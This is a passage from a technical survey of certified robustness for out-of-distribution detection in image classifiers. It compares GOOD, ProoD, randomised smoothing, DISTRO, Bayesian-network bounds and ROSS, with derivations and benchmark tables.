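By the AAUC column, ACET looks much better than GOOD80 on CIFAR-10. The certified figures have two advantages that this column doesn't show.

GOOD80's guarantees extend well beyond the radius used in training. At 0.03, three times that radius, its GAUC against CIFAR-100 falls from 42.3% to 32.6%. ACET's AAUC falls from 74.5% to 34.5%. That leaves ACET's score against the attacks Bitterwolf and colleagues tried only 1.9 points above the score guaranteed for GOOD80 against all attacks.

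Certified figures are also easier to reproduce. Meinke and colleagues tested the released GOOD80 network again with their own attacks:

| GOOD80 against | GAUC, 2020 | GAUC, retested | AAUC, 2020 | AAUC, retested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 42.3% | 42.5% | 48.2% | 63.9% |
| SVHN | 38.0% | 37.5% | 48.7% | 67.4% |
| Classrooms | 55.2% | 55.2% | 66.9% | 83.6% |

The GAUCs agree to within half a point, about as closely as expected given the smaller samples in the second test. The AAUCs differ by 16 to 19 points for the same network. The later attacks were weaker against GOOD80, perhaps because they did not reuse images that had worked against other networks. The later figures alone would therefore make it look considerably more robust than it is.

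### Why label robustness costs more accuracy

Certified training for label robustness lowers accuracy much more. Mao and colleagues compared methods on one four-layer CIFAR-10 network. Training on attacked images gave 81.2% accuracy at a radius of 2/255 and 69.3% at 8/255, while training on IBP bounds gave 63.0% and 42.2%.

The main difference is that label certificates cover balls around in-distribution images, so the network's output must change a lot between a cat and a dog but very little under small changes to either. Training for tight interval bounds makes this harder because it restricts the weights. In Mao and colleagues' experiments, the methods with the tightest intervals had the lowest accuracy.

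A low-confidence certificate covers a ball around an OOD image, not around the images that the network has to classify. The ideal output around an OOD image is constant, which is the easiest case for IBP because the network can switch off the neurons that respond to its classes. Those neurons can still respond to a real cat or dog, where no interval bound restricts them. Training on the bounds affects in-distribution images only through the shared weights, and on CIFAR-10 the effect is mostly lower confidence. GOOD's high accuracy does not make it a better form of robust training, since a tiny change to a photograph of a dog may still make GOOD80 classify it as a cat.

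In 2020, Bitterwolf and colleagues contrasted GOOD80's 90.1% with the 71.2% that Gowal and colleagues had reached with label certificates at 2/255, a slightly smaller radius than 0.01. That gap has since narrowed. These are some of the CIFAR-10 results from the 2026 study by Kaulen and colleagues, who checked the best networks from their search with α,β-CROWN:

| Method | Accuracy, 2/255 | Certified accuracy, 2/255 | Accuracy, 8/255 | Certified accuracy, 8/255 |
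|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 71.4% | 55.5% | 51.0% | 35.4% |
| CROWN-IBP | 76.3% | 60.9% | 52.5% | 34.4% |
| SABR | 82.0% | 64.1% | 56.1% | 34.3% |
| MTL-IBP | 79.9% | 64.5% | 54.2% | 35.3% |

Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the network provably classifies correctly throughout the ball. CROWN-IBP uses linear relaxation for the last bound and IBP for the earlier layers. SABR runs an attack and then propagates only a small box around the point it finds. MTL-IBP adds the loss at an attacked point to the IBP loss, with adjustable weights. SABR and MTL-IBP do not train on a sound bound, so their guarantees come entirely from the verifier that checks the finished network.

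At 2/255, the best accuracy in the table is now about 8 points below GOOD80's instead of 19. At 8/255, certified accuracy has improved little, from about 32% for the networks of Gowal and colleagues in 2018 to 35.4% for the best result here. Even these numbers are somewhat optimistic, because Kaulen and colleagues followed the usual practice of choosing settings on the test images. When they used separate images instead, every method did worse at 2/255.

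Their study also suggests that GOOD may be able to do better than its published results. Plain IBP performed much better than its reputation once the search could adjust how long training stayed with the ordinary loss and how much weight that loss kept. Bitterwolf and colleagues chose GOOD's settings mainly to keep training stable, and they used no normalisation layers, which are now standard in certified training.

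SABR's small boxes could also be useful for low confidence. A box of size zero around the most confident point would give something like ACET, and the full ball gives GOOD. In the label experiments of Mao and colleagues at 2/255, SABR, the intermediate choice, had 75.6% accuracy and 57.7% certified accuracy, compared with 63.0% and 51.3% for IBP. An intermediate version of GOOD might likewise keep more of the confidence and the ordinary AUC.

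Training with SABR would probably require a verifier that takes much more computation than IBP, which is all GOOD's guarantees need. For one SABR network that Kaulen and colleagues retrained at 2/255, linear relaxation alone certified 46.3% of the test images, while the original developers had reported 62.8% with branch and bound. Checking the selected SABR networks at that radius took 1,585 hours with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image, and 227 hours with a limit of 100 seconds.

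## Putting the guarantee in a separate detector

GOOD requires a single network to classify images and also have tight interval bounds. Meinke and colleagues divide the work between two networks. Their model, ProoD (from "Provable out-of-Distribution detector"), combines an ordinary deep classifier with a small detector that estimates only whether the input is in-distribution, and the proof concerns the detector alone.

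### One bound for any number of classes

Let $p(i\mid x)$ be the detector's estimate of the probability that $x$ is in-distribution, and $s_y(x)$ the classifier's softmax probability for class $y$. ProoD's final probability is

$$p(y\mid x)=p(i\mid x)\,s_y(x)+\frac{1-p(i\mid x)}{K}.$$

This is CCU's formula with a trained network in place of the two density models. Substituting $p_{\text{in}}/(p_{\text{in}}+\lambda p_{\text{out}})$ for $p(i\mid x)$ gives CCU back.

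Since $s_y(x)$ is at most 1, every $x'$ in the ball satisfies

$$p(y\mid x')\;\le\; p(i\mid x')+\frac{1-p(i\mid x')}{K}\;=\;\frac1K+\frac{K-1}{K}\,p(i\mid x').$$

The right-hand side increases with $p(i\mid x')$, so

$$\max_{x'\in B(x,\varepsilon)}\max_y\, p(y\mid x')\;\le\;\frac1K+\frac{K-1}{K}\max_{x'\in B(x,\varepsilon)} p(i\mid x').$$

With ten classes and a detector whose output never exceeds 0.1 on the ball, the confidence is at most 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1, or 19%.

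The detector has a single output $g(x)$, with $p(i\mid x)=1/(1+e^{-g(x)})$, so ProoD needs only an upper bound $\bar g$ on $g$ over the ball, however many classes there are. GOOD has to bound all $K(K-1)$ logit differences, because any class could become the most confident one. To certify a threshold of 25% with ten classes, $p(i\mid x)$ must stay at or below 1/6 over the ball, which means $\bar g\le-\log 5\approx-1.61$.

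Replacing $s_y$ with 1 makes the proof independent of the classifier, so the bound holds for a classifier of any depth, even where an attack has raised the softmax confidence to 100%. However, the bound is no tighter for a classifier whose own confidence stays low throughout the ball.

The mixture leaves the ranking of the classes unchanged, since

$$p(y\mid x)-p(z\mid x)=p(i\mid x)\,\big(s_y(x)-s_z(x)\big)$$

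and $p(i\mid x)$ is always positive. ProoD therefore has exactly the accuracy of the classifier inside it.

The detector limits the confidence on genuine images too, because the same inequality applies to them. If $p(i\mid x)=0.5$ for a photograph of a dog, a ten-class ProoD cannot assign any class more than 55% confidence. ProoD's GAUC also cannot be higher than that of its detector alone, because an in-distribution image's confidence can exceed an OOD image's certified bound only if the detector's output on the in-distribution image exceeds the detector's upper bound around the OOD image.

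### Training in two stages

Meinke and colleagues first train the detector by minimising

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{in}}\big[\log(1+e^{-g(x)})\big]+\mathbb{E}_{\text{out}}\big[\log(1+e^{\bar g(x)})\big].$$

This is the usual loss for a two-way decision, except that it uses the interval bound $\bar g$ instead of $g$ for unrelated images. It still uses $g$ for in-distribution images. If $g=-2$ at an unrelated image but $\bar g=1$ on its ball, the image contributes 1.31 to the loss instead of 0.13.

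The detector has three convolutional and two fully connected layers. The radius grows to 0.01 over the first 300 of 1,000 epochs, much as in GOOD. GOOD's training sometimes failed, but this training was very stable, and on CIFAR a tenth of the epochs would have been enough. Meinke and colleagues tried ten detector designs with five to eight layers and found no relation between size and GAUC.

The second stage freezes the detector and trains the classifier with the outlier-exposure loss, applied to the mixture $p(y\mid x)$. (The printed pseudocode sums probabilities where the loss requires their negative logarithms, so an implementer should follow the formulas.) The detector has to stay frozen because this loss doesn't contain $\bar g$, so further changes to $g$ could destroy the bound.

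The second stage is optional. An existing outlier-exposure classifier can go straight into the mixture, which suits a deployed system that is impractical to retrain. Its accuracy stays the same and its ordinary AUC barely changes. For CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100, skipping the second stage gave a GAUC of 44.7%, compared with 46.1% when it was included. For a classifier of animal photographs tested on flowers, the figures were 50.1% and 57.5%. With the same detector, the certified bounds around OOD images are identical in both versions, so the gain comes entirely from higher confidence on in-distribution images.

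### The bias shift

The detector's loss gives equal weight to genuine images and worst-case OOD images, as if half of all inputs were OOD. This makes $p(i\mid x)$ low even for many genuine images, which hurts ordinary detection. Meinke and colleagues correct this by adding a constant Δ to $g$ after the first stage. If the detector were perfect, $e^{g(x)}$ would be the odds that $x$ is in-distribution, and adding Δ would multiply those odds by $e^{\Delta}$. A shift of 3 therefore corresponds to assuming about 20 genuine inputs for every OOD input.

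Suppose a ten-class classifier gives a genuine image 95% confidence, and the unshifted detector gives it a score of 0.7. The unshifted detector's score provably stays below 0.1 around an OOD image.

| Δ | Genuine inputs per OOD input | Confidence on the genuine image | Certified bound around the OOD image |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 69.5% | 19.0% |
| 3 | 20 | 93.2% | 72.2% |
| 6 | 403 | 94.9% | 98.0% |

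At Δ = 6, the genuine image's confidence is almost what the classifier alone would give, but the OOD bound now exceeds it, so this pair no longer counts towards the GAUC. At larger shifts, ProoD becomes an ordinary outlier-exposure network without useful guarantees.

If training could adjust Δ in the second stage, it would increase it. A larger Δ raises the confidence on genuine images, which lowers the loss. It adds little to the loss on unaltered OOD images, because the classifier is already learning to be unconfident there, and the loss has no term for the rest of the ball around each one.

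Meinke and colleagues instead trained a classifier for each whole-number shift from 0 to 6 and compared them on held-out images from the training out-distribution. They chose the shift with the highest GAUC among those with a better AUC than outlier exposure, or the shift with the highest AUC if none qualified. The chosen shifts were 3 for CIFAR-10, 5 for CIFAR-100 and 4 for Restricted ImageNet, a set of ImageNet photographs showing nine types of animal.

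### Low confidence far from the data

ProoD also avoids the rise in confidence that Hein and colleagues proved for ordinary ReLU networks. The detector's output is $g(x)=w\cdot h(x)+b$, where $h(x)$ is the output of its last hidden layer. That layer uses a plain ReLU, so $h(x)$ is never negative. Meinke and colleagues make every output weight negative by writing it as $w_j=-e^{t_j}$ and training $t_j$.

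Along a ray $\beta x$, the detector eventually stays in one polytope, where $h(\beta x)=\beta Ux+c$ for a fixed matrix $U$ and vector $c$. Since $h$ cannot become negative however large β is, no entry of $Ux$ is negative. If $Ux\neq0$, at least one entry is positive, and therefore

$$g(\beta x)=\beta\,w\cdot Ux+w\cdot c+b\;\to\;-\infty .$$

The detector's output tends to 0, and by the bound above the confidence tends to $1/K$.

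The condition $Ux\ne0$ fails when the last hidden layer is constant along the end of the ray. Even then, the confidence cannot approach 100%, because $w\cdot h(x)$ is never positive and so $g(x)\le b$ for every input. Because of this cap, a detector with $b=0$ could not give any image a probability above 50%, so Meinke and colleagues start $b$ at 3.

They also searched for rays along which the detector's output stays high. Starting from random points on a sphere of radius 100, they increased $g$ for 20,000 steps, then for another 20,000 at radius 1,000. The output still fell to zero along all 100 directions they found.

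PreLoad, the method of Rashid and colleagues, also relies on a sign constraint, but it needs squared features because its extra logit has to outgrow the classifier's logits. Linear growth is enough for ProoD because its detector is separate from the classifier and its output doesn't have to outgrow those logits.

Franco, Korth and colleagues (2023) note in *Diffusion Denoised Smoothing for Certified and Adversarial Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection* that this limit doesn't necessarily improve detection, because inputs usually stay within a fixed range.

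### Results on three datasets

The classifier was a ResNet18 for the two CIFAR datasets and a ResNet50 for Restricted ImageNet. The training out-distribution was OpenImages for CIFAR and the remaining ImageNet classes for Restricted ImageNet. Meinke and colleagues report these accuracies:

| Dataset | Ordinary | Outlier exposure | ProoD |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 95.01% | 94.91% | 94.99% |
| CIFAR-100 | 77.38% | 77.25% | 77.16% |
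| Restricted ImageNet | 96.34% | 97.10% | 97.25% |

Detection results at ε = 0.01 were as follows:

| In-distribution | OOD test set | AUC, outlier exposure | AUC, ProoD | GAUC, ProoD | AAUC, ProoD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 91.1% | 89.8% | 46.1% | 46.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 97.3% | 98.3% | 53.3% | 54.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | Classrooms | 100.0% | 100.0% | 58.3% | 59.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | Smooth noise | 99.9% | 99.9% | 38.2% | 38.8% |
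| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 77.4% | 76.6% | 17.3% | 17.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | SVHN | 92.3% | 91.5% | 19.7% | 19.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | Classrooms | 100.0% | 100.0% | 22.5% | 23.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | Smooth noise | 99.5% | 98.9% | 9.0% | 9.0% |
| Restricted ImageNet | Flowers | 96.9% | 96.9% | 57.5% | 58.0% |
| Restricted ImageNet | Aircraft | 99.7% | 99.8% | 67.4% | 67.9% |
| Restricted ImageNet | Cars | 99.9% | 99.9% | 65.7% | 66.2% |
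| Restricted ImageNet | Smooth noise | 98.0% | 98.6% | 52.7% | 53.5% |

As far as Meinke and colleagues know, the guarantees for Restricted ImageNet were the first of their kind on high-resolution images. Flowers are the hardest of the three photographic test sets for Restricted ImageNet, perhaps because insects are one of the animal classes and people often photograph them on flowers.

The GAUC and AAUC are never more than 1.4 points apart in this table, so a tighter verifier could hardly improve the guarantees. The low values also reflect real vulnerability, since an attacker can reduce the AUC against CIFAR-100 from 89.8% to 46.8%. The worst-case AUC of GOOD80 is much less certain. When Meinke and colleagues retrained it on OpenImages, its GAUC against SVHN was 43.4% and its AAUC was 76.8%.

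Uniform noise is an exception. On CIFAR-10, ProoD has a GAUC of 35.0% against it but an AAUC of 94.7%. The gap arises because the proof assumes a softmax confidence of 100%, which the attacks rarely reach near uniform noise. The interval bounds don't cause the gap, since the detector alone scores 46.7% on both measures. Outlier exposure alone has an AAUC of 98.2% against uniform noise, although a stronger attack might lower that figure.

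The guarantees also extend beyond the training radius. At 8/255, about three times that radius, the four GAUCs for CIFAR-10 fall by only 6 to 8 points.

### Where the guarantees are weak

On CIFAR-100, the detector alone has a GAUC of 52.1% against CIFAR-10, but ProoD's is 17.3%. The large shift accounts for much of this drop. If the unshifted detector has an upper bound of 0.5 around an OOD image, Δ = 5 raises the certified confidence bound to 99.3%. An in-distribution image then needs confidence above 99.3% to count towards the GAUC, and a classifier that mislabels almost a quarter of its test images probably won't reach that often.

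ATOM, which is trained on attacked images, had AAUCs between 50.3% and 80.7% on the same four test sets, but its accuracy was only 68.3% and it has no certificate. On CIFAR-10, by contrast, ProoD's guaranteed scores were higher than ATOM's and ACET's scores under attack on every test set except smooth noise.

The results also depend on the choice of unrelated images. Replacing OpenImages with 80 Million Tiny Images raised ProoD's ordinary AUC for CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100 from 89.8% to 96.0% but lowered its GAUC from 46.1% to 41.9%. For CIFAR-100, the selection rule gave Δ = 1 after the same change, and the GAUCs rose to between 23.1% and 33.9%.

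At a threshold that accepts 95% of genuine images, the certificates are as weak for CIFAR-100 and Restricted ImageNet as for CIFAR-10. The certified false positive rate for both was 100% on every test set in the table. The attacks also reached 100% on every set except the classrooms, where they reached 99.3%, so loose bounds are not the main cause of the high certified rates. Without an attack, the Restricted ImageNet model accepted 18.5% of the flowers, 0.5% of the aircraft and none of the cars.

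The detector alone does better on this measure. Its certified false positive rates for those three photographic sets were 64% to 68%, so it provably rejects about a third of the images everywhere in their balls. But it accepts about half the unaltered aircraft and car images. A system could keep that guarantee by applying a second threshold to the detector's output, though it would then reject more genuine images.

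ProoD doesn't protect the labels of genuine images either. When Franco and colleagues attacked the released CIFAR-10 model, its accuracy fell from 95.5% to 2.7% with changes of up to 2/255, and to zero at 8/255. A user who needs robust labels can put a robustly trained classifier into the mixture. Meinke and colleagues tried one with an accuracy of 87.35% without attacks and 58.5% under attacks at 8/255. ProoD keeps both figures the same because it doesn't change the ranking of the classes. The combined model had GAUCs of only 10% to 19%, but its ordinary AUCs were almost unchanged.

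### Is it almost free?

The paper's title describes the guarantees as "(almost) for free", which is true for accuracy. Over five training runs on CIFAR-10 with 80 Million Tiny Images, ProoD averaged 95.60% accuracy and outlier exposure 95.56%. Their AUCs against CIFAR-100 were also close, at 96.0% and 96.1%. The claim is weaker for models trained on CIFAR-100 with the same unrelated images, where the AUC against CIFAR-10 fell from 83.9% to 80.5%.

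The detector also needs little memory. It takes 11 MB, compared with 135 MB for GOOD's network, and adds less than a third to the size of the classifier. Training the detector on CIFAR took about 16 hours on one graphics card. Each classifier took a little over four hours, so trying all seven shifts adds about 30 hours. The shorter schedule for the detector would remove most of those 16 hours.

Compared with GOOD, some of the saving comes at the expense of the guarantees:

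| Unrelated images | Network | Accuracy | GAUC, CIFAR-100 | GAUC, SVHN | GAUC, classrooms | GAUC, smooth noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenImages | GOOD80 | 87.4% | 47.1% | 43.4% | 70.6% | 72.9% |
| OpenImages | GOOD100 | 87.0% | 48.1% | 34.9% | 74.6% | 76.1% |
| OpenImages | ProoD | 95.0% | 46.1% | 53.3% | 58.3% | 38.2% |
| Tiny Images | GOOD80 | 90.1% | 42.5% | 37.5% | 55.2% | 57.3% |
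| Tiny Images | GOOD100 | 90.1% | 54.5% | 56.3% | 61.0% | 66.6% |
| Tiny Images | ProoD | 95.5% | 41.9% | 48.8% | 47.6% | 55.8% |

Meinke and colleagues call ProoD's guarantees comparable to GOOD's, if slightly worse. This is accurate for GOOD80 with Tiny Images, but with OpenImages, ProoD is 12 points behind GOOD80 on classrooms and 35 points behind on smooth noise. GOOD100 with Tiny Images has better guarantees than ProoD on all four sets, but its ordinary detection is much worse, so ProoD is still the better choice for most uses.

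GAUC also doesn't show how the shift hurts systems with a fixed threshold. With Δ = 3 and ten classes, certifying that confidence is at most 25% requires the detector's unshifted output to stay below 1% throughout the ball, compared with 16.7% when there is no shift. A small Δ would suit such a system better, though ordinary detection would be somewhat worse.

### Later work

Franco and colleagues retrained ProoD with a 50,000-image subset of OpenImages. Averaged over a wider range of test sets, its GAUC for CIFAR-10 was 63.4% and its certified false positive rate was 91.9%, slightly better than in the original experiments. These figures may be unreliable, because the table that reports them also gives ATOM a GAUC of 97.6% and an AAUC of only 62.8%, and a guaranteed score cannot exceed the score under attack.

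Most later research on robust OOD detection has not pursued certificates. The survey *Out-of-Distribution Data* (2024) found only limited work on provable guarantees and no standard way to test robust detectors. *HALO* (Lyons Keenan, Erfani and Leckie, 2025) adapted a training method for robust classification to OOD detection and improved the average AUC under attack by 7.07 points over the next best method.

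There is little public sign of practical use. ProoD's code repository had 28 stars and 4 forks in August 2024 and had not changed since October 2022, according to its Ecosyste.ms index entry, *Provably Robust Detection of Out-of-distribution Data (almost) for free*.

The design doesn't depend on IBP, because the detector's loss accepts any upper bound $\bar g$. One alternative is a network with a known Lipschitz constant $L$, which limits how fast its output can change with its input. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras et al., 2026) reviews a decade of such networks, which can be certified in one forward pass. If $L$ refers to Euclidean distance, the bound on a CIFAR image's l∞ ball would be $\bar g=g(x)+L\sqrt{3072}\,\varepsilon$, or $g(x)+0.55L$ at ε = 0.01. Franco and colleagues instead kept ProoD's detector and placed a denoiser in front of the classifier, with certificates from randomised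 smoothing.

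## Guarantees for smoothed and random networks

Interval and linear bounds apply to networks that give each input one fixed output. Some models average their outputs over random draws, either of noise added to the image or of the network's weights. A low-confidence guarantee for such a model limits only the average, so single draws may exceed the threshold.

### Averaging the confidence over noise

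Randomised smoothing can turn any classifier into an averaging model. Let $c(x)$ be the network's confidence at $x$, and define the smoothed confidence

$$\bar c(x)=\mathbb E\big[c(x+\delta)\big],\qquad \delta\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2 I).$$

*Certifying Confidence via Randomized Smoothing* (Kumar, Levine and colleagues, 2020) bounds how far such an average can move when the input stays within Euclidean distance $R$ of $x$ (an l2 ball). The theorem covers any score with a known range, including the confidence.

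Suppose $\bar c(x)=e$, and let $x'$ lie at distance $R$ from $x$. The noise clouds around the two points overlap, so a function with a low average over one cloud cannot have an arbitrarily high average over the other. The worst case is the function between 0 and 1 that has average $e$ around $x$ and the highest possible average around $x'$. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma from statistics, this function equals 1 where the second cloud is densest relative to the first, and 0 elsewhere. For two Gaussians of equal width, that region is a half-space on the side of $x'$. It contains a share $e$ of the cloud around $x$, so its boundary lies at a distance of $-\sigma\Phi^{-1}(e)$ from $x$ in the direction of $x'$. Moving the centre to $x'$ brings it closer to the boundary by $R$, and therefore

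$$\bar c(x')\;\le\;\Phi\Big(\Phi^{-1}(e)+\frac R\sigma\Big).$$

Setting the right-hand side equal to τ gives the certified radius $\sigma\,(\Phi^{-1}(\tau)-\Phi^{-1}(e))$.

This bound uses only the average. Kumar and colleagues get a better one from the distribution of the scores. Let $q$ be the share of noisy copies of $x$ whose confidence is at least some level $s$. The confidence is at most $s$ on the other copies and at most 1 on these, so the same argument gives

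$$\bar c(x')\;\le\; s+(1-s)\,\Phi\Big(\Phi^{-1}(q)+\frac R\sigma\Big).$$

Their full theorem combines many levels.

The median has a simpler bound. If $R < -\sigma\Phi^{-1}(q)$, fewer than half the copies around $x'$ reach $s$, so the median is at most $s$.

For example, take a ten-class network with σ = 0.25 and τ = 25%. Suppose its average confidence on noisy copies of an OOD image is at most 15%, and none of 100,000 sampled copies reaches 20%. A binomial bound then shows, with 99.9% confidence, that $q$ is at most 0.0069%.

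| Smoothed quantity | Information used | Certified l2 radius |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | the average | 0.09 |
| Mean | the average, and that confidence is never below 10% | 0.16 |
| Mean | the share of copies that reach 20% | 0.57 |
| Median | the share of copies that reach 20% | 0.95 |

The corners of the l∞ ball of radius 0.01 around a CIFAR-10 image are at a Euclidean distance of 0.55 from the image, so the last two certificates cover the whole ball. Covering it using the average alone would require a σ of about 1.5, which is more than the full pixel range.

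The radius also depends on the statistical method. Kumar and colleagues use an inequality that holds for all levels $s$ at once. Here it gives only $q\le0.62\%$, which would make the radius in the third row 0.24.

The median has a large radius, but it can be 20% even when almost half the noisy copies have a confidence of 100%. The example also assumes that the network stays unconfident on very noisy images of unfamiliar things. To be useful, it would also have to stay confident on equally noisy images of its own classes.

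Kumar and colleagues proved upper and lower bounds on confidence but tested only the lower bound, which keeps the confidence in a predicted class above a threshold. Their experiments therefore give no figures for low-confidence guarantees. However, many ImageNet images in those experiments had large certified radii for the label but low softmax scores, so a label certificate cannot replace a low-confidence guarantee.

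### How this differs from a relaxation bound

A smoothing certificate applies to the smoothed model, not the network inside it, so it does not protect a system that calls the original network once per image. *Position* (2025), which argues that certified robustness does not yet imply security, makes this distinction explicit by describing smoothing as a reinterpretation of the model.

The certificate covers every point in the ball, but it may be wrong because it is computed from a random sample. If the failure probability is 0.1% per image, at most ten of 10,000 certificates will be wrong on average. The deployed system must also estimate its average at each new input. If it uses 1,000 noisy copies of the input, a standard bound at the same 99.9% level allows an error of almost 6 percentage points, so its threshold needs a margin.

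Certifying one ImageNet label by sampling 100,000 noisy copies takes about 110 seconds on a single graphics card, according to *RRISE* (Park, Joe-Wong and colleagues, 2026), while IBP needs the equivalent of about two forward passes. Certifying a label also requires choosing which class to certify. The standard Gaussian method, introduced in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019), uses a small sample to guess the top class and a separate sample to count its votes. A bound on the confidence itself avoids this step.

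Smoothing works for any architecture. The proof treats the network as a black box, so depth doesn't loosen the bound, and the same proof covers networks with normalisation layers or curved activation functions.

### DISTRO

DISTRO, by Franco and colleagues, is a version of ProoD with a denoiser in front of the classifier. It adds Gaussian noise to the image and passes the result through a diffusion model, a network trained to remove such noise. The denoiser runs for a single step because further steps would destroy information about the original image and add details that were not in it.

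These are the results for CIFAR-10, with the detection figures averaged over several OOD test sets:

| Measure | ProoD | DISTRO |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 95.5% | 95.5% |
| Accuracy under attack, 2/255 | 2.7% | 73.3% |
| Accuracy under attack, 8/255 | 0.0% | 27.1% |
| AUC | 98.7% | 98.7% |
| AAUC, l∞ radius 0.01 | 64.2% | 83.2% |
| GAUC, l∞ radius 0.01 | 59.6% | 59.5% |

The GAUC is a worst-case guarantee, and it comes entirely from ProoD's detector, so the denoiser cannot lower the certified bounds.

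The improvement under attack is less certain. Franco and colleagues note that the denoiser's randomness disturbs the gradients and makes standard attacks much less effective, so stronger attacks might remove some of the gain. When they retrained both methods with the same type of classifier, the AAUC rose only from 64.6% to 71.7% on CIFAR-10 and 49.2% to 51.9% on CIFAR-100.

They also propose a smoothing certificate for the l2 norm. If the smoothed model's highest class probability $p$ is above one half, then within a distance of $\sigma\Phi^{-1}(p)$ it stays below

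$$p+\sqrt{\tfrac2\pi}\;\Phi^{-1}(p).$$

The proof multiplies the radius by a limit on how steeply a smoothed function can rise, and this limit is twice as large as it needs to be. For $p=60\%$, the formula gives 80%, whereas the bound of Kumar and colleagues gives 69% on the same ball. Above about $p=66\%$, the formula exceeds 100% and so gives no guarantee.

More seriously, the theorem excludes images with $p\le\tfrac12$, where a low-confidence guarantee is most useful. Franco and colleagues give these images a score of 0 in their l2 version of GAUC. An OOD image with an average confidence of 45% thus gets the best possible score, although with their noise level of 0.12 the other bound would allow that average to reach 61% at a distance of only 0.05. They also replace the confidence on in-distribution images with its upper bound and let the radius vary from image to image. DISTRO's l2 score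 of 89.0% is therefore not a lower limit on its AUC under attack and cannot be compared with the GAUCs for l∞ balls.

### Bayesian and dropout networks

Bayesian networks, with their random weights, and Monte Carlo dropout networks, with their randomly switched-off neurons, both average the softmax output over many runs.

*Verification of deep probabilistic models* (Dvijotham, Garnelo and colleagues, 2018) developed an early guarantee for random models. It bounds the probability that a single draw violates a linear condition, for every input in a set. Berrada and colleagues instead bound the average softmax probability of each class, which such a network outputs. Their bound needs no sampling and holds with certainty.

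Let $y$ be the vector of logits, which is random even when the input $x'$ is fixed. For any function $\lambda(y)$,

$$\mathbb E\big[p_k(y)\mid x'\big]\;\le\;\max_y\big(p_k(y)-\lambda(y)\big)\;+\;\max_{x'\in B(x,\varepsilon)}\mathbb E\big[\lambda(y)\mid x'\big],$$

where $y$ ranges over all logits within known bounds. To see why, subtract $\lambda$ inside the average, add it back, and bound the two parts separately. Berrada and colleagues call $\lambda$ a functional multiplier, because it generalises the numerical multipliers that Lagrange's method attaches to constraints.

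Setting $\lambda=0$ gives the bound for the worst possible draw of the weights, while $\lambda=p_k$ makes the inequality exact but leaves the original problem unsolved. A linear $\lambda$ is a practical compromise because its average depends only on the average weights. The same step works at every layer, and gradient descent adjusts the multipliers, just as it adjusts the slopes in linear relaxation.

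Suppose a two-class dropout network has a logit difference of $h$ half the time and 0 otherwise, where $h$ lies between 0 and 4 over the ball. The highest average confidence is then halfway between 98.2% and 50%, or 74.1%. Bounding the worst draw gives 98.2%. The best linear multiplier gives 88.1%, because the average difference never exceeds 2.

At the last layer, the method must maximise a softmax probability minus a linear function. Berrada and colleagues solve this exactly by checking every combination of logits at their lower limit, at their upper limit or in between. For ten classes there are 59,049 combinations, which a cluster of processors can handle in milliseconds, but for a hundred classes there would be about $5\times10^{47}$.

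They tested networks that had no special training for verification. The in-distribution was MNIST with handwritten letters as OOD images, or CIFAR-10 with CIFAR-100:

| Network | l∞ radius | GAUC, earlier bounds | GAUC, functional multipliers | AAUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian, MNIST | 0.01 | 55.4% | 65.0% | 86.9% |
| Bayesian, MNIST | 0.05 | 18.9% | 36.1% | 88.8% |
| Dropout, MNIST | 0.01 | 0.0% | 29.8% | 71.6% |
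| Dropout, MNIST | 0.05 | 0.0% | 3.1% | 44.0% |
| Dropout, CIFAR-10 | 0.001 | 0.0% | 29.5% | 67.4% |

These are worst-case guarantees for networks on which simpler bounds often prove nothing, but on CIFAR-10 they are much weaker than those of networks trained for IBP. GOOD80 and ProoD have GAUCs of 42.3% and 46.1% against the same OOD images, even at a radius ten times as large. The dropout network's bounds took about seven minutes per image on one or two processor cores. Much of its true robustness remains unknown because its GAUC and AAUC differ by 38 points, compared with less than one point for ProoD.

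The method requires every random quantity to be bounded, so Berrada and colleagues truncate the Bayesian network's Gaussian weights at three standard deviations, and the guarantee applies to this truncated network.

They also certified an ordinary network against random noise with an unknown distribution. Each pixel's noise is independent, has mean zero and stays within 0.04. The method bounds the average confidence over the noise for every such distribution. With an exponential term added to the multiplier, the GAUC on MNIST was 23.2%, compared with 5.4% for worst-case noise. This guarantee suits a faulty sensor but not an attacker, who can change all the pixels together in the most harmful direction. The experiment also limits how heavy the noise's tails may be, but the 0.04 range already implies a stricter limit, so a tighter result may be possible.

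### ROSS: smoothing without a certificate

A smoothed detector can resist known attacks without having any guarantee. Stoica, Hekal and Lomuscio (2026), in *A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing*, add noise with σ = 0.1 to 25 copies of each image and compute a detection score, such as the confidence, for every copy. Their method, ROSS, starts with the median $S$ of these scores. It also measures their spread $m$, the median distance from $S$, because scores tend to vary more around OOD images. The final score is

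$$\min(S,t)+\max(0,\,S-t)\Big(1+\frac{0.05}{m}\Big),$$

where $t$ is the value that 95% of in-distribution validation images exceed. The spread affects only images whose median is above $t$. Without this restriction, the method would also reward OOD images with stable but low scores.

On CIFAR-10, attacks that raised the confidence on OOD images by changing pixels by up to 8/255 reduced the AUC of plain confidence to 3.8%. With ROSS, it was 52.7%. More noise does not always help. With another base score, called GEN, these were the results:

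| Noise σ | AUC without an attack | AUC under attack, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.025 | 91.2% | 18.9% |
| 0.1 | 84.7% | 54.3% |
| 0.25 | 58.8% | 50.5% |

Stoica and colleagues attacked the base score directly. They also tried attacking ROSS itself, which was weaker, and gradient-free attacks, which failed at these radii. These results are reasonable evidence of robustness, but they aren't a proof, and later attacks have broken other detectors that looked robust.

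The median bound can certify ROSS only within a much smaller radius than the attacks used. An image's final score exceeds $t$ exactly when its median does, so a certificate for the median at $t$ would also apply to ROSS. But even if all 25 copies score below $t$, the sample certifies an l2 radius of only 0.07 with 99.9% confidence. For a CIFAR-10 image, this covers an l∞ radius of 0.0013, about a third of one step on the 256-level pixel scale, while the attacks used a radius of eight steps.

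### Cheaper certificates and unfamiliar inputs

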